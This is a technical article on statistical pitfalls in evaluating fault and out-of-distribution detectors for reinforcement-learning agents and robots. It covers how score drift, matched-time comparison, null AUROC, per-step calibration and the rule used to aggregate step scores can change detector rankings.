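### When AUROC really is unaffected

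Changing the class balance leaves AUROC unchanged on average only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Richardson and colleagues kept these distributions fixed in their simulations, drawing positive and negative scores from normal distributions. The typical AUROC was the same with one positive per negative as with one per 99 negatives, but AUPRC changed drastically.

They then used real data on which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Resampling the negatives at random did not change AUROC on average. Adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised AUROC but did not change AUPRC, because these easy negatives scored below every positive.

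A later onset usually changes the mix of pre-onset steps as well as their number, because it adds steps from later phases of the task. These may be easier or harder to tell from perturbed steps. The pre-onset segment is also longer if an evaluator keeps warm-up steps that another would discard. Scores may be high during warm-up because the agent is still correcting a random starting state, or because a window-based detector doesn't yet have a full window.

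If phase $k$ supplies a share $q_k$ of the negatives, and $\text{AUROC}_k$ compares the positives with that phase alone, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_k q_k\,\text{AUROC}_k$$

Changing the onset time can reverse a ranking because it changes the mix of negatives. Suppose the first 50 steps of each episode are a start-up phase. Detector C has an AUROC of 0.4 against start-up steps and 0.9 against later ones, while detector D has 0.75 against both. With onset at step 100, half the negatives are start-up steps, and D ranks higher, at 0.75 to C's 0.65. With onset at step 400, only an eighth are, and C ranks higher, at 0.84 to D's 0.75. The reversal occurs even if the post-onset scores are identical in the two tests. Scores that steadily rise or fall over a clean episode have the same kind of effect.

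In practice, a later onset would change the post-onset scores too. The creeping fault in OOD-RL-Bench takes 200 steps to reach full strength, so with onset at step 490 it would reach at most a twentieth of its final increase before the episode ended. The benchmark measures its shift in the observation distribution in pre-onset standard deviations, so a longer prefix can alter the size of the shift. A fault that multiplies each change of state has no effect once the craft is at rest on the ground, because its state no longer changes. A difference in AUROC between two onsets may therefore reflect a different perturbation as well as different negatives.

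### Thousands of steps, few independent observations

A long pre-onset segment adds many negative steps, but they provide much less information than the same number of independent steps would, because neighboring steps are similar. The craft's position changes little from one step to the next, and the detector's score often changes little too. Some detectors add further correlation. For example, each of DEXTER's ten-state windows shares nine states with the next.

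A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If the correlation between scores $k$ steps apart is $\phi^k$, the average of $n$ scores is about as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}$$

independent ones. Nasvytis and colleagues illustrate their correlated noise with a coefficient of 0.95. If a detector's scores were as strongly correlated as that, the 334 positive steps of a LunarLander episode would be worth about nine independent observations and the 166 negative steps about four. The formula applies to averages of scores and not exactly to AUROC, but the loss of information is similar in kind.

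OOD-RL-Bench's results suggest a loss of this order. Mittag and colleagues put the post-onset labels on clean episodes and calculated an AUROC for each. If all 500 steps were independent draws from one distribution, these values would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. The reported standard deviations range from 0.117 to 0.257, depending on the detector. For CUSUM and kernel density, which are at the upper end of that range, an AUROC from a whole episode varies about as much as one from six or seven independent steps. Part of this variation comes from real differences between episodes, such as how soon the craft lands, but those differences also affect many steps of an episode at once.

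For this reason, Mittag and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes rather than steps. Moving the onset from step 166 to step 490 would add 324 negatives per episode, but the ten remaining positives would be consecutive steps of a single event. Running more episodes improves the precision of the comparison far more reliably than lengthening the pre-onset segment.

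## Scores that drift during an episode, and comparison at matched times

A detector's score can rise late in an episode even when nothing is wrong. If the negatives are the steps before onset, this rise increases AUROC whether or not the detector responds to the novelty.

In LunarLander, ground contact is an obvious source of such a rise. The craft first falls through open space, where its next state follows smoothly from the current one. When its legs touch the ground near the pad, the velocities change abruptly and the two contact flags switch from 0 to 1. A model that predicts the next state is likely to make larger errors on these steps, because contact is harder to predict than free flight and because the thirty training episodes contain few examples of it. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) note in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement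 Learning*, a follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench, that the errors of learned models typically rise later in an episode, particularly near its end or at contacts.

Some scores fall during an episode instead. A craft at rest on the pad stays in almost the same state for many steps, so the clean data are dense there and a kernel density detector gives low scores. A fault must then raise the score by more than it has fallen before the post-onset scores exceed the earlier ones. Comparison with pre-onset steps therefore favors detectors whose clean scores rise over those whose clean scores fall.

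### A step counter with a perfect AUROC

As an extreme case, suppose a detector ignores the sensors and outputs the current step number. Every score after onset is higher than every score before it, so the detector's AUROC is 1 in every episode and for every perturbation, including one that has no effect.

Random onsets don't solve the problem, because the counter still has an AUROC of 1 within each episode wherever the onset falls, so the average over episodes is also 1. Pooling many equally long episodes with evenly spread onsets lowers the AUROC, because a late step may be a negative in one episode and a positive in another. The integral is the same as for the best constant scorer, so the pooled AUROC is again 5/6.

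Danesh and Fern, Haider and colleagues, and Nasvytis and colleagues all used random onsets and took their negatives from before the onset, so drift could have raised or lowered their figures.

### How matched-time comparison works

OOD-RL-Bench handles drift by comparing each perturbed run with a clean twin over the same steps. For the five perturbations that edit a recording, the twin is the unedited recording. For the four live faults, it is a second run with the same seed and no fault. The perturbed run's scores from step 166 onwards are the positives, and the twin's scores from the same steps are the negatives. The benchmark computes an AUROC for each episode, averages these for each perturbation, and then averages over the nine perturbations.

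A full-length episode has 334 positives and 334 negatives. The step counter produces the same numbers in both runs, so its matched-time AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A four-step example with the onset at the third step shows how the choice of negatives can reverse a ranking. The scores are invented.

| Detector | Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | perturbed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
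| Counter | clean twin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sensor-based | perturbed | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Sensor-based | clean twin | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The fault raises the sensor-based detector's score by two points. But the detector's clean scores are lower after step 2, so its raw AUROC is 0.75, compared with 1 for the counter. At matched times, its AUROC is 0.875 and the counter's is 0.5.

As a fault becomes weaker, the matched-time AUROC approaches 0.5, because the perturbed run and its twin are identical at zero strength. The raw AUROC approaches the value that drift alone produces, so only matched-time figures can be read against a chance level of 0.5. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's matched-time AUROC for the fault that multiplies every change of state falls from 0.927 to 0.608 as the fault's strength drops from 0.8 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

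### Matched sets, not matched pairs

The matched-time AUROC compares every perturbed score with every score from the twin, not just the one at the same step. A full-length episode has 111,556 such pairs, and only 334 of them contain two scores from the same step. "Matched-time" means that the perturbed and twin scores cover the same set of time steps, so neither class contains later steps than the other.

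Drift within the post-onset period can therefore hide a real response. Suppose the clean scores on four post-onset steps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fault adds 0.5 to each. The perturbed score is higher at every step, but only ten of the sixteen pairs of perturbed and clean scores are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.625. With $n$ steps and the same pattern, the AUROC is $(n+1)/(2n)$, which for 334 steps is about 0.50, or chance level.

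An evaluator can check for this by also reporting the share of steps on which the perturbed score exceeds the twin's. In this example the share is 100%. This share is less useful as a main measure, because a consistent difference too small to matter would also give 100%.

### The null AUROC

The AUROC from clean episodes with post-onset labels, known as the null AUROC, measures drift directly. A detector without drift should average 0.5, because no step in these episodes is abnormal. OOD-RL-Bench uses the null AUROC to adjust the raw figure:

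$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{adj}} = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ \text{AUROC}_{\text{raw}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{null}} + 0.5)\bigr)$$

The minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 and 1. In the four-step example, the counter's null AUROC is 1 and its adjusted AUROC is 0.5. The sensor-based detector's null AUROC is 0.25, so its adjusted AUROC is 1.

The table shows the null AUROC and mean matched-time AUROC of each detector in the benchmark. The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reconstruct clean states, and its score is the reconstruction error. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the average clean state, adjusting for the spread of each variable and the correlations between variables.

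| Detector | Null AUROC | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.675 | 0.874 |
| Rolling time-series features | 0.642 | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | 0.376 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | 0.457 | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.812 | 0.539 |
| CUSUM | 0.637 | 0.495 |

Scores from six of the eight detectors rise during clean episodes, with 95% confidence intervals entirely above 0.5. Kernel density scores fall, with an interval from 0.267 to 0.492. Only the autoencoder's interval includes 0.5.

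For Mahalanobis distance, Lyapunov divergence and CUSUM, the null AUROC is higher than the matched-time AUROC. These detectors separate early from late steps of a normal flight better than they separate faulty from normal flight at the same times. The same is true of PEDM for the main-engine fault. Its matched-time AUROC of 0.636 was the best of any detector for this fault, but it would get a raw AUROC of about 0.675 from episodes with no fault.

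### Raw against matched results

Lyapunov divergence has a mean raw AUROC of 0.901, which would normally be considered strong, but at matched times it falls to 0.539, close to chance. PEDM falls much less, from 0.935 to 0.874. The ranking doesn't reverse, because PEDM is ahead on both measures, but its lead grows from 0.034 to 0.335. Someone who saw only the raw figures might choose Lyapunov divergence if it needed less compute, and would get a detector that hardly distinguishes faulty from normal flight.

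The paper gives mean raw AUROCs only for these two detectors and leaves the other six to its released result files, so its printed figures don't show whether any pair of detectors changes order between the raw and matched-time measures. Lyapunov divergence and kernel density seem likely to. Kernel density leads at matched times, 0.730 to 0.539, but to lead on the raw measure too, it would need a mean above 0.901 over nine perturbations.

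One of those perturbations replaces each state with one from at most ten steps earlier. Kernel density scores each state separately, so its post-onset scores are almost the same as in the clean run but slightly delayed. Kernel density's raw AUROC for this perturbation should therefore be near its null value of 0.376. The other eight perturbations would then have to average about 0.97, including the main-engine fault, on which no detector exceeded 0.636 at matched times. The reversal is an estimate, which the raw results for kernel density would confirm or refute.

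### Why subtracting the null AUROC is only a diagnostic

If subtraction removed drift correctly, the adjusted AUROC would be close to the matched-time AUROC. Applying the formula to the mean figures gives 0.589 for Lyapunov divergence, above its matched-time value of 0.539, and 0.760 for PEDM, below its matched-time value of 0.874. The adjusted values rank the two detectors in the same order as the matched-time values, but the gap between them is about half as large.

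Part of the problem is that AUROC can't exceed 1. A detector that perfectly separates post-onset from pre-onset steps has a raw AUROC of 1 whether or not its clean scores drift, but the formula still subtracts the drift. Its highest possible adjusted AUROC is therefore 1.5 minus its null AUROC, if that is below 1. This limit is 0.825 for PEDM and 0.688 for Lyapunov divergence. Kernel density has a null AUROC of 0.376, so a raw AUROC of 0.6 would give it an adjusted AUROC of 0.724. That is higher than Lyapunov divergence could reach even with perfect separation, so the adjustment can itself reverse the ranking of two detectors.

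The adjustment can also fail for live faults, because the null AUROC measures drift along the clean flight and a faulty craft may fly a different course. If the craft never lands, its scores contain no rise from landing, but the formula still subtracts one. OOD-RL-Bench therefore treats the adjusted figure as a diagnostic for drift, not as a replacement for AUROC. A null AUROC far from 0.5 is a good reason to distrust a raw result, but the correct result can't be calculated from it.

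### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The benchmark's figures come from one policy in one environment. In their follow-up, Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors in six environments: LunarLander, the swinging two-link arm Acrobot, the simulated bodies HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and treated each policy, not each episode or step, as one independent observation. The main comparison used the four perturbations they could control in every environment: sensor noise, missing readings, a shift in the distribution of observations, and a stuck actuator. They tested each perturbation at five strengths, which they chose before looking at any detector's results.

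The study also introduced a detector called ACTI, for action-conditioned transition irreversibility. It uses one model to predict how the state will change, given the current state and action, and another to predict the previous state, given the next state and the same action. ACTI takes the difference between the log-likelihoods that the two models assign to an observed transition, measures how far this difference is from its usual value at that time step, and averages the result over the last twenty steps. A second version, STI, leaves out the actions.

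When Mittag and colleagues put post-onset labels on clean episodes, eight of the fifteen detectors significantly separated the labelled steps from the earlier ones. These included PEDM, CUSUM, the rolling time-series features and ACTI itself, but not STI, ensemble disagreement or two versions of DEXTER. Drift therefore occurs outside LunarLander and in more than one kind of detector. The study doesn't report the size of the null AUROCs, though, and a small drift can be significant with enough data. A detector without a significant result may also still drift in some of the environments.

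A null AUROC depends on the policy and the environment as well as the detector, so evaluators need to measure it again in each new test. Ensemble disagreement, for example, was among the seven in the follow-up, although its null AUROC in the original LunarLander test was 0.669 (confidence interval 0.623 to 0.712).

### Checking that a real signal remains

A procedure that removes drift might also remove evidence of the fault. To check this, Mittag and colleagues divided each perturbed episode and its twin into blocks of 25 steps. They randomly kept or swapped the labels "clean" and "perturbed" in each block, then recalculated the mean matched-time AUROC. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what values would arise if the labels were unrelated to the scores. Swapping whole blocks keeps neighboring steps together, which matters because their scores are correlated.

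All fifteen detectors significantly exceeded this distribution after correction for multiple testing, so each retains some real signal when scores are compared at matched times. But the test pools all environments and perturbations, so it doesn't show that a detector responds to any particular fault. Lyapunov divergence passed with a mean matched-time AUROC of only 0.630, and in Breakout its AUROC was 0.439, which is below chance.

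Zero-strength perturbations reproduced the clean episodes exactly, as the matched-time comparison requires. Shuffling the actions did not change the state-only detectors' scores, so no information about actions had leaked into those scores.

### The gain from using actions: 0.09 or 0.010

An early pilot with a single policy compared steps after onset with steps before it in the same episode, and using actions appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09. In the main study, which used matched times and ten policies per environment, ACTI beat STI by only 0.010 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.011). Mittag and colleagues cite the gap between the two results as evidence that comparing steps within an episode can exaggerate results.

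Drift is a plausible explanation, since ACTI separated the labels on clean episodes and STI did not. But the main study changed both the source of the negatives and the number of policies, so the two figures don't show how much each change contributed to the difference. A single policy could have been unusually favorable to ACTI. In the main study, average gains in the six environments ranged from 0.001 to 0.024, far below 0.09, but averages over ten policies don't show how much individual policies vary.

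The mix of perturbations may also matter, because the gain from using actions varies greatly between perturbations and the study's brief account of the pilot doesn't list the ones it used. For delayed observations in LunarLander, which were not part of the main comparison, STI has a matched-time AUROC of 0.517 and ACTI has about 0.68, a gain of about 0.16. On the four perturbations in the main comparison, STI averages 0.949, which leaves little room for improvement. The 0.010 gain is a fair estimate of the value of actions for those four perturbations, but not in general.

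The existing data could separate these explanations. Calculating the pre-onset comparison for all ten policies would isolate the effect of the choice of negatives, because both figures would use the same episodes, scores and perturbations.

### When the twins part ways

Matched-time comparison uses scores from the same time step, but not necessarily from the same situation. This makes no difference for edited recordings, but after a live fault, one craft may be on the pad at step 300 while the other is still in the air.

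Suppose a detector's score depends only on whether the craft is in flight (1) or on the ground (2). The clean craft lands at step 250 and spends 250 of the 334 post-onset steps on the ground. If a fault delays the landing to step 350, the perturbed craft spends only 150 of those steps on the ground, and the matched-time AUROC is 0.35. If the fault instead brings the landing forward to step 200, the AUROC is 0.575. The detector appears worse than chance or slightly useful depending on when the perturbed craft lands, although it measures the same thing in both cases.

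Whether to count such differences as detection depends on the purpose of the test. A late landing is reasonable evidence for an operator who only wants to know that something has changed, but it isn't enough to identify a broken actuator, because wind or a heavy load might also delay the landing. OOD-RL-Bench deliberately includes consequences such as late landings.

If the perturbed craft crashes at step 250, its unperturbed twin may have 250 later scores with no counterpart. The evaluator should drop these scores, because keeping them would again mean comparing the two classes at different times. The comparison then covers only the period before the crash.

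### Comparison without a twin

An exact twin requires a simulator that can repeat a run from the same seed. A physical robot can't repeat a flight with the same gusts of wind, and in deployment nobody has a fault-free copy of the run in progress.

A tester without twins can still match times by comparing the scores of all perturbed runs with those of all clean runs at each step, then averaging the resulting AUROCs over the steps. With twenty runs of each kind, every step has 400 pairs. Both scores in a pair come from the same step, so drift common to all runs can't affect their order. But differences between runs now add noise, because a craft that starts in a difficult position may score higher throughout.

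*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) applies the same idea to failure detection in robots that follow written instructions. Episode length in its test reveals whether the robot failed, so the paper compares each run only with others that have lasted equally long, a method called risk-set detection. This method can compare runs late in the task, whereas cutting all runs to the same short opening would allow only early detection.

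Runs that last equally long may still be a selected group. If a fault quickly crashes the runs it affects most, the runs left at step 400 are the ones it affects least, and the AUROC at that step will understate the fault's overall effect.

### Calibrating the score at each time step

Matched-time comparison changes the test and leaves the detector as it is. The alternative is to remove the drift from the score itself, using the usual clean score at each time step. If $\mu_t$ is the mean of the clean scores at step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ is their standard deviation, the calibrated score is

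$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Subtracting the clean mean at each time step requires clean runs but no twins, so it can also be used in deployment. In the earlier example, the clean scores were 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fault added 0.5 to each. After subtraction, every clean step scores 0 and every perturbed step scores 0.5, so the matched-time AUROC rises from 0.625 to 1. Calibration can therefore change a detector ranking even when the negatives already come from matched times.

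ACTI calibrates the difference between its two log-likelihoods separately at each time step, using twenty clean episodes held out from training, and takes the absolute value of the result. Mittag and colleagues compared this with using a single mean and standard deviation for all time steps. At the middle strength, calibrating at each step raised the matched-time AUROC by 0.009 (interval 0.007 to 0.012) and made the first alarm come about 16 steps earlier. The gain in AUROC is small but comparable to the 0.010 gained from using actions.

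Robot-failure researchers use the same idea to set alarm thresholds. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a threshold that varies over time from the scores of successful runs. They used conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold on held-out normal data so as to limit the chance of a false alarm in a new normal run. *Foresight* (2026), which detects failures in long manipulation tasks, gives the calculation in full. For each successful calibration run $i$, it finds the largest calibrated score in the run:

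$$R_i = \sup_t \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

It then takes a high quantile $\hat q$ of these values, for example one that 90% of the runs stay below, and raises an alarm at the first step where

$$s_t \ge \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$$

Rearranging the inequality gives $(s_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t \ge \hat q$, so a varying threshold on the original score is the same as a constant threshold on the calibrated score. But AUROC does not use a threshold, so a paper that sets its alarms with a varying threshold and calculates AUROC from the original scores leaves the drift in its AUROC.

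A constant threshold on the original score has to be high enough to accommodate the highest normal scores at any point in the run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets such a threshold at the 90% quantile of the maximum scores of its calibration runs. If normal scores are about 1 in flight and 5 at landing, the threshold will be around 5 or higher, and a fault that raises the score from 1 to 3 in flight will go undetected. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) rejects fixed thresholds for this reason, and *FailureSpot* (2026) also uses a threshold that varies with the normal scores over the run.

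The threshold has to account for false alarms over the whole run, not just at each step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also tested a simpler threshold, based on the mean and standard deviation at each step without taking the maximum over the run. It was more sensitive but gave more false alarms, because the chance of at least one grows with the number of steps. If each of 334 independent steps had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run would be 97%. Correlation between steps lowers that figure, but it would usually remain far above 1%.

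The evidence that varying thresholds improve failure detection in robots is less direct. Xu and colleagues report better results than STAC, an earlier method with a constant threshold, but their method also uses a different score. As with ACTI's pilot, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Calibration at each step works best when events happen at about the same time in every run. If landing times vary widely, the mean at step 250 combines craft in the air with craft on the ground and describes neither. A normal craft that lands unusually late can then get a high score. Calibrating separately for each phase, such as before and after the legs touch the ground, might work better, but a fault that changes the phase would be harder to detect.

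Calibrating the mean and standard deviation does not guarantee that the drift is gone, as ACTI's result on clean episodes shows. One possible reason is that ACTI uses absolute values. Suppose that early in the episode half the clean runs score 0 and half score 1. Every run is then one standard deviation from the mean, so every calibrated absolute score is 1. Later, 19 runs out of 20 score 0 and one scores 1. The 19 now have a calibrated absolute score of 0.23, so a typical run's score falls even though the calibration used the correct mean and standard deviation at both times. An evaluator should therefore calculate a detector's null AUROC after calibrating it, and use matched-time negatives if the null AUROC is far from 0.5.

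## Turning step scores into an episode score: maximum, mean and their relatives

Per-episode AUROC needs one score per episode, so an aggregation rule must first reduce the 500 step scores from a 500-step run to one number.

### The common rules

Let $s_1, \dots, s_T$ be the step scores of an episode with $T$ steps.

| Rule | Episode score | Kind of perturbation it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | strong response on a few steps, even one |
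| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | weak response on many steps |
| Sum | $\sum_t s_t$ | same as the mean if all episodes are equally long |
| High quantile, such as the 95th percentile | the score that 95% of the steps do not exceed | moderate response on more than 5% of the steps |
| Mean of the top $k$ | average of the $k$ highest step scores | response on roughly $k$ steps |
| Last value | $s_T$ | response that grows or persists until the end |

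The sum of an episode's step scores is $T$ times their mean, where $T$ is the number of steps. If every episode has the same $T$, the sum and the mean rank episodes the same way, so they have the same AUROC. If the lengths differ, the rankings can differ, and so can the AUROCs.

The mean of the top $k$ scores equals the maximum when $k=1$ and the mean of all scores when $k=T$, and values of $k$ in between give a compromise between the two. A high quantile is less sensitive to isolated scores than the maximum is. In a 500-step episode, 25 steps lie above the 95th percentile, so a few stray high scores in a clean run barely change that percentile. A fault that affects only ten steps also barely changes it, however high those ten scores are.

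Using the last step's score as the episode score makes sense for a detector that accumulates evidence over time, such as CUSUM, or for a fault that builds up gradually. It misses a fault whose effect has passed by the end of the episode.

Normal events can also dominate the maximum. If every landing scores about 8 and a fault in flight scores about 5, the maximum of each run comes from the landing, and the per-episode AUROC is close to 0.5. The mean doesn't have this problem, because the landing adds the same amount to it on average in runs with and without a fault.

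A single fault can produce a brief response in one detector and a long one in another. If a position sensor suddenly starts reading a little too high and stays that way, a detector that predicts how the state will change makes a large error when the reading jumps. After that, its predictions are roughly right again, because successive readings contain the same offset. A kernel density detector instead scores the displaced position at every step, though each score may rise only slightly.

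### AUROC under a simple statistical model

A simple model shows how much the rule matters. Assume all step scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 on unaffected steps, and the fault raises it to $d$ on $m$ of the $T$ steps in a perturbed run. Clean runs have no affected steps.

The mean of a clean run has expected value 0 and variance $1/T$. The mean of a perturbed run has expected value $dm/T$ and the same variance. The difference between them is normal, with expected value $dm/T$ and variance $2/T$, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

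$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mean}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{dm/T}{\sqrt{2/T}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{dm}{\sqrt{2T}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Only the product $dm$ matters, so a rise of 5 on one step has the same effect as a rise of 0.05 on each of a hundred steps.

For the maximum, start with the probability that it stays below some level $x$. This requires every step score to be below $x$, and because the scores are independent, the probabilities multiply:

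$$F_{\text{clean}}(x) = \Phi(x)^T, \qquad F_{\text{perturbed}}(x) = \Phi(x)^{T-m}\,\Phi(x-d)^m$$

The AUROC is 1 minus the probability that the perturbed maximum is the lower of the two. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{max}} = 1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{T-m}\,\Phi(x-d)^m \; T\,\Phi(x)^{T-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

This integral has no simple closed form, but it is easy to calculate numerically.

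The same reasoning gives the per-step AUROC when applied to single scores. An affected step scores higher than an unaffected one with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. An unaffected step after onset still counts as a positive, but it scores higher than another unaffected step with probability 0.5.

### A reversal with two detectors

Episodes in OOD-RL-Bench have 500 steps, 334 of them after onset. Suppose an invented detector A scores 5 higher on one step after onset and is otherwise unaffected, while an invented detector B scores only 0.3 higher, but on all 334 steps.

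For A, one of the 334 positive steps beats a negative step with probability $\Phi(5/\sqrt{2}) = 0.9998$, and the other 333 do so half the time. The per-step AUROC is therefore

$$\frac{0.9998 + 333 \times 0.5}{334} \approx 0.50$$

For B it is $\Phi(0.3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.58$. Neither value is impressive, but B is ahead.

The mean widens B's lead. For A, $dm$ is 5, and the AUROC is $\Phi(5/\sqrt{1000}) = \Phi(0.158) \approx 0.56$. For B, $dm$ is 100.2, and the AUROC is $\Phi(3.17) \approx 0.999$. A would need a spike of about 100 to match B.

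The maximum puts A well ahead. A clean run has the higher maximum only if A's spike falls below the highest of the other 999 scores in the two runs, which has a probability of about 0.049. That highest score must also come from the clean run, which has a probability of 500/999. The product is about 0.025, so the AUROC is about 0.98.

For B, the integral gives 0.68. We can check this roughly by counting scores above 3, which is near the typical maximum of 500 standard normal scores. A clean run has 0.67 such scores on average and a perturbed run has 1.38, about twice as many, so the highest score across the two runs comes from the perturbed run about two times in three.

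| What the AUROC compares | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Episodes, by last value | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Episodes, by mean or sum | 0.56 | 0.999 |
| Episodes, by 95th percentile | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Episodes, by mean of the top 10 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Episodes, by maximum | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The figures for the percentile and the top ten are normal approximations, and the last value assumes that A's spike comes before the final step. Averaging the ten highest scores brings the two detectors close together, because A's spike gets only a tenth of the weight, but the average is less noisy than the single highest score.

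A reader would usually dismiss detector A because of its per-step AUROC of 0.50, but the maximum of its step scores identifies perturbed runs almost perfectly. Detector B looks weak on single steps for a different reason, which is that each step provides little evidence. Only a rule that combines many steps makes full use of that evidence.

### A longer pre-onset segment

Now let the episodes last 2,000 steps and keep the 334 post-onset steps unchanged. The additional 1,500 steps all come before onset.

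| What the AUROC compares | A, 500 steps | A, 2,000 steps | B, 500 steps | B, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Episodes, by mean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Episodes, by maximum | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The per-step AUROC stays the same because the new negatives have the same distribution as the old ones. Both per-episode measures fall because the mean includes 1,500 more scores with no evidence of a fault, and the maximum has 1,500 more chances to be high by luck.

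Under this model, a longer pre-onset segment can't change which detector ranks first by the mean, because $T$ is the same for both detectors and their order depends only on $dm$. It can change which ranks first by the maximum. Suppose one detector's score rises by 0.6 on all 334 post-onset steps and another's rises by 3.5 on one step. With 500-step episodes, the first detector has the higher per-episode AUROC, 0.835 against 0.799. With 2,000-step episodes, the second does, 0.728 against 0.684. The first detector's AUROC falls more because the maximum of a longer run is higher, and a rise of 0.6 seldom lifts a score above it.

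An evaluator could avoid the dilution by aggregating only the steps after onset, in both the perturbed and the clean runs. But an operator doesn't know when onset occurs, so the resulting AUROC would overstate how well the detector works in use.

Robot-failure tests have a related problem when the recording stops soon after the failure begins. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built monitors that read the internal activity of robot policies. In simulations with a policy called OpenVLA, failed attempts ran to the step limit, and 64% to 66% of their frames came after the failure began. On a physical robot, the operator stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of frames came after the failure began. The main monitor's per-episode AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in the simulations but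 only 0.70 and 0.60 on the robot's two tasks.

The robot tests also had far fewer attempts. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether that explained the difference by cutting the simulated data to the same number of attempts, and the median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. They attribute the poor robot result to the short record of each failure. That is plausible, but the robot also ran a different policy on different tasks, and short failures gave the monitor less to learn from as well as less to detect.

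### When neighboring scores are correlated

Correlation between step scores affects the two rules differently. If scores $k$ steps apart again have correlation $\phi^k$, the mean is only about as precise as that of $T(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$ independent scores, and the AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mean}} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{dm}{\sqrt{2T}}\sqrt{\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}}\right)$$

With $\phi = 0.95$, the square root on the right is 0.16. In the 500-step example, the AUROC of the mean score falls from 0.999 to 0.69 for B and from 0.56 to 0.51 for A.

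In the extreme case, noise is constant within a run but differs between runs, so averaging removes none of it. B's AUROC by the mean then falls to 0.56, slightly below the 0.58 for single steps from different runs, because the steps before onset dilute the rise without any reduction in noise to offset this.

The maximum works better for A in this case because a clean run has only one random level and no longer has 500 chances to produce a high score by luck. A's AUROC by the maximum rises from 0.98 to 0.9998, while B's falls from 0.68 to 0.58.

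Correlation therefore increases A's lead when the episode score is the maximum and reduces B's lead when it is the mean. Two detectors with equal per-step AUROC can also have very different per-episode AUROC if one detector's noise averages out over a run and the other's doesn't.

### Rescaling the scores

Some detectors report a squared prediction error and others report its square root or logarithm. This choice doesn't change per-step AUROC but can change per-episode AUROC.

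Applying the same strictly increasing function to every step score in every run, such as the logarithm for positive scores, preserves the order of the scores, including ties. Per-step AUROC therefore does not change, whether the evaluator pools steps or averages over episodes.

The highest step in an episode also remains the highest, so

$$\max_t g(s_t) = g\left(\max_t s_t\right)$$

Each new episode score is $g$ applied to the old one, and $g$ preserves order, so the AUROC computed from the maximum is also unchanged. The same argument applies to the last value, and to a quantile defined as one of the observed scores instead of an interpolation between two.

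The argument fails for the mean because the mean of the logarithms is not generally the logarithm of the mean. In the following example, which uses invented scores, one detector outputs a score and a second outputs the base-2 logarithm of that score. The perturbation begins at step 3.

| Score | Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | perturbed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 9.25 | 32 |
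| Original | clean | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Logarithm | perturbed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.75 | 5 |
| Logarithm | clean | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |

Both detectors have a per-step AUROC of 0.875 within the perturbed run. If the episode score is the maximum of the step scores, both detectors rank the perturbed run above the clean one. If it is the mean, the original score still ranks the perturbed run higher, but the logarithm ranks the clean run higher. The per-episode AUROC for this pair of runs, using the mean, is therefore 1 for the original score and 0 for the logarithm.

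Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, does not affect AUROC, because the mean changes in the same way. Calibrating scores at each time step can change every AUROC discussed here, because it applies a different function at each step.

A curved rescaling can also make the mean behave like the maximum. If an evaluator replaces every score $s$ in the 500-step example with $e^s$, the AUROC by the mean rises from 0.56 to about 0.92 for A and falls from 0.999 to about 0.99 for B. The exponential makes A's spike so large that it still stands out after averaging over 500 steps. A general version of this rule is

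$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{\lambda s_t}\right)$$

This episode score approaches the mean of the step scores as $\lambda$ approaches 0 and their maximum as $\lambda$ grows. A paper that computes per-episode AUROC from mean step scores needs to give the exact scale of those scores, including any logarithm or square.

### What reinforcement learning studies report

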